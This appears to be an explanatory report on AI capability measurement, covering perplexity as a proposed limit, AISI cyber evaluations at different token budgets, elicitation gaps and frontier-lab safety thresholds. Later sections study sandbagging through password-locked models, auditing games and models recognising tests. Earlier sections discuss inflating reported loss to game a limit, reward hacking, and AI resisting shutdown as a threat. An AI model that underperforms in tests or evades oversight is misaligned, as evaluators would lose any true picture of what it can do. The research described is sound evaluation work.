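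## Prediction loss on a fixed text: a measure that needs no harness

Agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench need a harness, a token budget and a grading program, each of which can distort a trend. AI developers also measure how well a model predicts each next token of a text it has never seen, which requires none of these. In November 2026 OpenAI published such measurements for its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies base shared limits partly on them.

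### From probabilities to perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. At each point, the model gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If the model was certain of the right token, the loss is 0, and the less likely it considered that token, the higher the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average:

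perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, with an average of 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the average loss itself, which it calls log-perplexity.

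A fixed text works like a long series of anchor tasks. Each token is a question with a known answer, and the model gets credit for the probability it assigned to that answer. The harness, the budget and the judge drop out of Costa's score equation, leaving only the text and its version. There are no faulty tests to reject correct answers. A text of 100,000 tokens also provides 200 times as many observations as SWE-bench Verified has tasks, although neighbouring tokens are not independent.

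### What still has to stay fixed

Models can split the same text into tokens differently, which affects the average loss per token. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1%. If another model gives it the same probability but splits it into five tokens, the average loss falls to 0.92 and the perplexity to 2.5, although the second model predicts the text no better. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction for this effect in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens also removes it.

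Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 even if the model predicted the text equally well. If the figures are uncorrected, the change could have hidden some progress.

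The text must also stay out of the training data. If 5% of it leaked and a model predicted that part perfectly, a loss of 0.80 would fall to 0.76. OpenAI uses its own private code, which is less likely to end up in training data than a public benchmark.

Finally, developers have to measure the loss on the base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, because later training to give useful answers changes the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text. If the weights are secret, only the developer can make this measurement, so outsiders have to trust the result.

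### OpenAI's record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), on the grounds that most other methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence that models gain by learning to predict text. Some experiments support a close link between loss and ability. Du (2024) trained models of very different sizes on the same data, tokenized the same way, and compared their loss with their performance on 12 tasks. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance level until loss fell below a certain value.

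Pachocki similarly links levels of loss to abilities. The list below combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with a Chinese summary of the essay, 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Associated ability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
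| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | New abilities that nobody can yet name or test for |

OpenAI matched these abilities to loss levels only after models had acquired them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Extrapolating a trend in loss can therefore tell us when models might reach a loss of 0.70, but not whether that level is dangerous.

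Loss hardly fell in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers had turned from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The time horizon on METR's tasks rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5, and loss reflected almost none of that gain.

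### Seven times faster

Loss began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight segments, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR notes that standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

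The difference matters for a warning because loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would take nearly three years at the old one. But the steep segment covers only about nine months of one company's models. The old rate also averages two very different periods, since loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely moved. Much of the sevenfold increase in the rate comes from comparing 2026 with that flat period.

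The measurement may exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small. Ord also points out that developers now train more heavily on code, which would lower loss on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of results agreed closely. That makes heavier training on code a less likely explanation, although OpenAI's models could differ.

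Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and quickly used computing power it could not exploit before. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

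AI may also be speeding up the research. According to 杨, Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining methods and that a flood of advances could follow as early as 2027. In that case, the steep fall could continue or become steeper.

Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model. Problems specific to OpenAI cannot explain that drop, but a single model is little evidence of a lasting change in pace.

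Neither of two task-based measures, Epoch AI's index and MCI (a capability measure from METR's November update), departed from its trend when OpenAI's loss did. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Reasoning at length before answering can raise a model's benchmark score but does not affect its loss, so the two need not move together. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

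### Limits that developers would share

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki's essay does not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

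Eight days later, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the broader aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, which is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far it surpasses them. Even a perfectly aligned system, they write, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could therefore loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before each step, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a yardstick.

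Loss has an advantage over training computation, which regulators have used as a proxy for capability. Better methods can lower loss without more computation, and a limit on computation would miss that improvement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

But loss does not measure ability relative to people. Somebody would have to decide which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority over them, and OpenAI's list gives only rough, retrospective matches.

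### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

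The first is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, in figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss is still somewhat informative, since GPT-4.5 had lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither model had o1's kind of reasoning training.

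Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise their reported loss without weakening their models, for example by changing how they train or how they format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to make a model give 10% of its probability to a meaningless symbol at every step, and then discard that symbol whenever it appeared. This would cut every other probability by a tenth and add 0.105 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.865, slightly better than GPT-4.5, while remaining just as capable. An auditor would probably notice this trick, but might not notice an unusual choice of training data.

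This is mainly a problem when a binding limit is based on loss, because a developer that uses loss only for its own forecasts has no reason to distort it.

Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. If a training task's reward is flawed, a model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

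Part of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity together with other measurements, and acknowledged that a model's written reasoning can greatly improve its results without lowering its loss. Kaplan would add three measures: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. All three require testing the finished model on tasks, which again requires choosing a harness.

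### How much progress loss can miss

Ivanov estimated how much AI improves when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss, corrected for differences in splitting text, and its release date:

index = constant + a × loss + c × date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (52%) would have continued with loss unchanged. At the full pace, models would reach a threshold 10 points away in nine months. If loss stayed constant, they would still reach it in about 17 months, and a chart of the loss would show no change before they did.

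Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. If a limit were actually imposed, developers would also move people and computing power into the kinds of training that loss doesn't measure, so progress could be faster than estimated from past data.

Loss is useful for early warning because a developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning has turned the base model into a capable agent and before anyone has built a harness for it. An unexpectedly low loss is a reason to prepare safeguards and tests early. But a steady loss is not evidence of safety, because the base model may become much more capable in later training.

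Loss is harder to compare between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Comparing the losses directly would require a common text kept secret from every developer, and a trusted third party with access to each company's base models to run the test. The companies would not have to agree on a harness, but the test would still show only each company's progress from pretraining.

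## What a fixed setup leaves unmeasured: budgets, tools and further training

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect most of what reinforcement learning later adds to a model. A fixed agent setup captures that gain, because evaluators run it on the finished model. But it can still miss what the same model would do with more tokens, better tools or further training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured part of this gap in cybersecurity, where underestimating a model could be harmful.

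### Successive models in one simulated attack

AISI's exercise The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, and nobody defends the network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

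At that budget, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of its 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in 6 of 10 runs. The difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance, but the newer version also finished a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the first version had never done. A trend with one point per model name would not show a change between versions.

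AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who allowed 10 million would have recorded no completions. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether five models' scores had levelled off by 100 million tokens. They counted a score as level if, at its current slope, a tenfold larger budget would add less than one percentage point. Three models' scores were still rising. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one, though short of 32 steps on average.

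The number of steps completed is a rough measure of ability because the steps form a chain. A model that gets stuck on one step gets no credit for later steps it could have done. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder exercise with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not whether the public versions would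 refuse the task. When success goes from never to always in one generation, evaluators know that models have passed a certain level, but they cannot estimate a growth rate from the result.

### A doubling time that depends on the budget

To estimate growth rates, AISI uses a larger set of narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill. It calculates a time horizon at 80% success and has limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens in a simple harness. AISI acknowledged in May that this understates what models can do. It kept the limit so that models from different dates would be comparable, and because the strongest models would otherwise solve almost everything, making their horizons impossible to calculate.

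In July, AISI also estimated the horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens. The doubling times below are for leading models released over the previous year and come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of the best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
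| Doubling time | 67–91 days | 40–50 days |

Suppose a threshold lies at 56 hours. If we take the middle of each range, the small-budget trend reaches it after 4.8 doublings of 79 days each, or just over a year. The large-budget trend reaches it after two doublings of 45 days each, or three months. An attacker who can pay for 50 million tokens would then have the dangerous ability about nine months earlier than the small-budget trend predicts. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10.

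The figures for the large budget are less certain. In May, the longest task in the set took people 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. The steeper trend is also based on few models, and the newest ones are the hardest to measure.

A fixed budget did not produce a steady growth rate either. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, before the July figure of two to three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded the February trend by a wide margin, although that estimate had looked robust because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

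Small budgets hold back strong models partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 of METR's and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which only newer models have a chance of solving. The relationship is loose, though. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens, so newer models may need far fewer tokens than the pattern suggests.

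Changing the token budget affected comparisons between models less than it affected the growth rate. At both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, however, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For estimating how long defenders have before a hacking ability becomes freely downloadable, the choice of tasks matters more here than the choice of budget.

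### Budgets outside cybersecurity

Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual published budget on five benchmarks with a larger one, and averaged the gain over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
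| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A simpler explanation for the small gains on the two software benchmarks is that their usual budgets were already large.

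A model's score also depends on how the harness lets it use its tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 9 points when they got no feedback and 25 when the harness marked each answer right or wrong. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but not for someone asking a question that nobody has answered.

Some of these effects shrink in newer models. McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. Allowing only one attempt therefore understates older models' abilities more and makes progress look faster than it is. The limit on total tokens has the opposite effect, so evaluators cannot know in advance whether a fixed setup will overstate or understate progress.

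Time limits create similar gaps. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 times the normal time on Terminal-Bench. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the plain harness Terminus-2. With more time, most of the difference disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference fell from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly made the models faster, and the strict time limit made this difference in speed look like a difference in ability. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except with some small models, so most remaining failures had other causes.

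A model's reasoning setting can matter as much as its budget. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 agent tasks and counted a task only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Moving from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.3% to 55.9% and GPT-5.4 from 57.8% to 60.2%, so GPT-5.4's lead shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. Almost all of Gemini's gain came between medium and high, so an evaluator who had tried only low and medium would have concluded that effort hardly mattered.

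### What further training adds

Before budgets became so large, researchers worried more about prompting, tools and fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published gains from such methods. To compare them, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most methods it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

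If developers increase their training computation fivefold each year, a method that improves performance as much as a fivefold increase delivers a year of that growth at once. But gains from different methods don't simply multiply, because two methods may fix the same weakness. Each figure is also specific to the benchmarks in the original study, which often suited the method.

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. In the same basic harness, the model solved 5% of the tasks straight after pretraining and 30% after OpenAI's further training. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a system that had the model propose eight actions at each step and chose the best. With these additions, the model solved 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. OpenAI's training multiplied the odds of success by about 8, and METR's additions multiplied them by 1.4.

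METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. This evidence is limited reassurance about dangerous abilities, for two reasons. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training, whereas someone with the weights could use any kind. The tasks were also ordinary, such as building a simple website, and OpenAI had probably already optimised the model for them. A specialised skill that the developer never trained might have more room to improve.

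In guidelines from the same month, METR (2024) proposed that a test should measure the abilities people could plausibly reach by enhancing a model, rather than those of the model as it is. A fixed setup measures less than this because it includes the developer's training but not anyone else's.

### Three shapes of gap

A gap's effect on an early warning depends on how the gap changes over time. If the measured time horizon doubles every four months and is three doublings below a threshold, the trend gives 12 months of warning.

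| Gap between true and measured horizon | True doubling time | True warning |
|---|---|---|
| Always a factor of 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Grows steadily from 1 to 4 in a year | 2.4 months | 7.2 months |
| A new method multiplies horizons by 4 in month 5 | 4 months, with one jump | 5 months |

A constant factor of 2 shortens the warning by one doubling time, as the lead-time formula implies, and evaluators can correct for the factor once they have measured it.

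In the example with a growing gap, the measured horizon doubles three times a year and the gap doubles twice, so the true horizon doubles five times a year, or every 2.4 months. AISI's results also suggest a growing gap. If the trend at 50 million tokens is 60% steeper than at 2.5 million, the gap between the two horizons doubles roughly every four months, compared with every six months in the example.

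In the third case, the trend is accurate until the new method appears. By month 5 the model is 1.75 doublings below the threshold, and the method adds two, so the model crosses the threshold at once, seven months before the date projected from the old trend. Claude Code's effect on CORE-Bench was similar, as was the jump on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize let models keep their earlier reasoning.

Developers can use a safety margin to allow for sudden gains, which no trend can predict. METR's 2024 protocol includes such a margin. A developer worried about a fourfold jump could prepare as if every model had four times its measured horizon. At a doubling time of four months, the safeguards would have to be ready eight months sooner. The size of the margin is hard to choose because past jumps indicate future ones only roughly.

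### Which gaps a regular comparison can reveal

Repeatedly testing models in both the fixed setup and a best-effort one can reveal the first two kinds of gap, but not measure them precisely. Suppose two comparisons a year apart put the gap at 1 and then 4, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the true doubling time in the example could be from about 2.1 to 2.9 months. That range is still narrow enough to show that the measured four months is wrong.

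The best-effort setup needs a larger budget as well as a better harness. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer let the model solve new tasks. This testing is expensive because the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five require another 50 million tokens per run.

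A comparison covers only methods that the evaluators know and can use, so it misses gaps that other methods would reveal, including methods nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this is a particular problem for models with public weights, because a developer cannot match the efforts of every outside researcher. It suggests forecasting improvements and monitoring them by repeating the best-effort tests. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous new method cannot withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

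Evaluators who can only send prompts to a model cannot detect abilities that require fine-tuning. They could include these abilities in a comparison if the developer gave them access to the weights or to a full training service. Refusals can also hide an ability, and DeepSeek V4 Pro at first refused some of AISI's tasks.

A model might also underperform deliberately. Comparing harnesses may not reveal this, since the model could hold back in both and the gap between its scores would then be small.

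### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether evaluators could recover a model's hidden abilities. The researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They knew how well the models performed with the password, so they could check whether fine-tuning restored that performance without it. A few good examples of the task were often enough to restore it fully, and training on one hidden skill often brought back others. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no good examples.

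Prompting is less dependable than fine-tuning for recovering hidden abilities. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities in models with a method designed to be harder to undo. Combinations of prompting techniques recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on a programming task. A best-effort setup that improves only prompts and tools could miss a hidden ability completely.

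*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a later exercise by AISI and others, made the evaluators' job more realistic by not telling them which models were hiding abilities. One team trained some of a group of models to underperform, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' scores, but it sometimes improved the other models too. A rise in score after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of an elicitation gap, but it does not prove that the model was hiding an ability.

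These results are encouraging for early warning because evaluators could often recover the missing ability with little effort. They may not carry over to a model that learned to underperform on its own. Researchers had added the hiding behaviour in a short stage of extra training, and that behaviour may be easier to undo than behaviour that developed throughout training. Fine-tuning also works best when evaluators have good examples, and there may be none for an ability that exceeds that of human experts.

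### Does an unchanging test become easier to recognise?

To underperform only in tests, a model must be able to recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations.

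A model that recognises a test may underperform, but it may also try just as hard or harder. An exercise like The Last Ones would look artificial even if the setup changed every year, because AISI tells the model to attack a network that nobody defends.

Still, later models could recognise an unchanging setup more easily. If its prompts, tool names or transcripts become public, developers may include them in training data. If newer models recognised the test more often and held back more, the gap between their scores and their actual abilities would grow, and a dangerous acceleration could look like steady progress.

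Evaluators could look for this by running the same model on two versions of a test that differ only in surface details, such as wording, file names and tool names. A model that holds back when it recognises the familiar version should do better on the disguised one. Leaked answers have the opposite effect, as Chen and colleagues found when disguising SWE-bench tasks lowered scores. The two effects could cancel out, so equal scores would not rule out either. Using tasks that have never been public would remove the leaked answers. If the model then did better on the disguised version, evaluators would have reason to suspect that it was holding back.

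## Did the trends give warning? Thresholds at AI companies

A trend in test scores works as a warning only if someone acts on it before a model crosses a threshold. AI companies have had written rules for when to act since 2023, and by late 2026 several of the forecasts could be compared with what happened. The most complete record is for AI that speeds up AI research, where Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold.

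### How companies tied tests to thresholds

Most of the 12 company policies collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set capability thresholds, but they differ in when they require tests and how they provide for warning before a model reaches a threshold.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the computation needed for a result counts as doubling the computation. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

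In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels: fully automating entry-level research work and dramatically accelerating progress. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could keep a model's existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The phrase describes a safety margin but doesn't specify its size.

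In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument for safety at each level.

Anthropic would now consider the threshold for AI research met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that it observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. The normal rate means both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. At double that rate, two years' progress would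 take one year. If computation and methods each normally improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at the doubled rate it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Google DeepMind has come closest to writing lead time into a rule. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines critical levels of capability, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets the alert thresholds for its "early warning evaluations" low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In September 2025, it added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable to the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added a category called Tracked Capability Levels in some fields. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework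 still relies on the company's internal judgement.

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

None of these rules requires a fixed setup. The companies have generally asked testers to bring out as much of a model's ability as they reasonably can, which is closer to a best-effort setup, but they don't specify the harness or the token budget. Testers can therefore test successive models differently under the same rule.

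### METR's six-month forecast

In November 2025, METR used a trend to judge the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain resources and keep itself running while people try to shut it down. Either could arise inside a company before the company releases a model, so METR asked what OpenAI might build over the next six months.

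The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times and used each sample to estimate a current horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It projected each estimate forward from 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had something similar in-house. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR took this value as the worst case. It set a ceiling of 20 hours to allow for other reasonable ways of projecting the trend.

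The method was cautious. If the horizon doubles every four months, a simple projection from the central estimate reaches only 6.4 hours in five months, or about 9 hours with the 60-day adjustment. METR also checked whether its harness was limiting the model's performance. With OpenAI's Codex as the harness, the estimated horizon was under an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks.

To get from a horizon to a level of risk, METR argued that AI agents usually do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, so a 20-hour horizon probably overstated their practical abilities. It also reasoned that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation. If reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it by hand, the speed-up stays below tenfold however fast the AI works. METR concluded that the risk over the following six months was very low,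 provided no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a separate forecast in January 2026 of the longest horizon at the end of the year, and revised it in March. The forecasts and later measurements were:

| Forecast or measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's worst case for OpenAI by April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
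| Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version tested in March 2026 | 16 hours or more |
| Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 | 24 hours |
| Cotra's March revision for the end of 2026 | over 100 hours |

METR's projection covered only OpenAI, and both measured models are Anthropic's, so their results cannot refute it. But anyone who took 13 hours 25 minutes as a worst case for the whole industry would have had little margin, because Opus 4.6 came close to it two months early and Mythos Preview apparently passed it in March.

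Even that comparison requires converting between test versions, because METR made the projection on version 1.0 of its tasks and took the later measurements on version 1.1. The newer version gave GPT-5 a horizon 55% longer and Claude Opus 4.5 one 11% longer. Applying those increases to the worst case gives about 15 to 21 hours, not counting the March correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Mythos Preview's horizon could have been above or below the converted worst case.

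The test also had little room left to measure longer horizons. METR had estimated the longest horizon it could measure by taking each task's results from the model that did best on it. The combined results gave a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven faulty tasks. The worst case was therefore close to the test's limit, and Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

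METR's conclusion about risk held up better than the margin it relied on. In June 2026, just after the six months ended, METR judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

### Which doubling time to believe

In a January forecast, Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra revised the guess to more than 100 hours, far above that range.

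The main difficulty was choosing a growth rate. Horizons had doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months more recently. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the two predictions and was consistent with both. The choice matters a lot for a warning because going from the model's 2.7-hour horizon to 20 hours takes 2.9 doublings, which is about 20 months at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one.

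Cotra chose a rate in between, equivalent to a doubling about every five months. The March revision implies a doubling every three and a half months after Opus 4.6. This is close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 12 hours in early February to about 96 hours at the end of December. The agreement is only rough support, because the November update uses different tasks and Opus 4.6's horizon is so uncertain.

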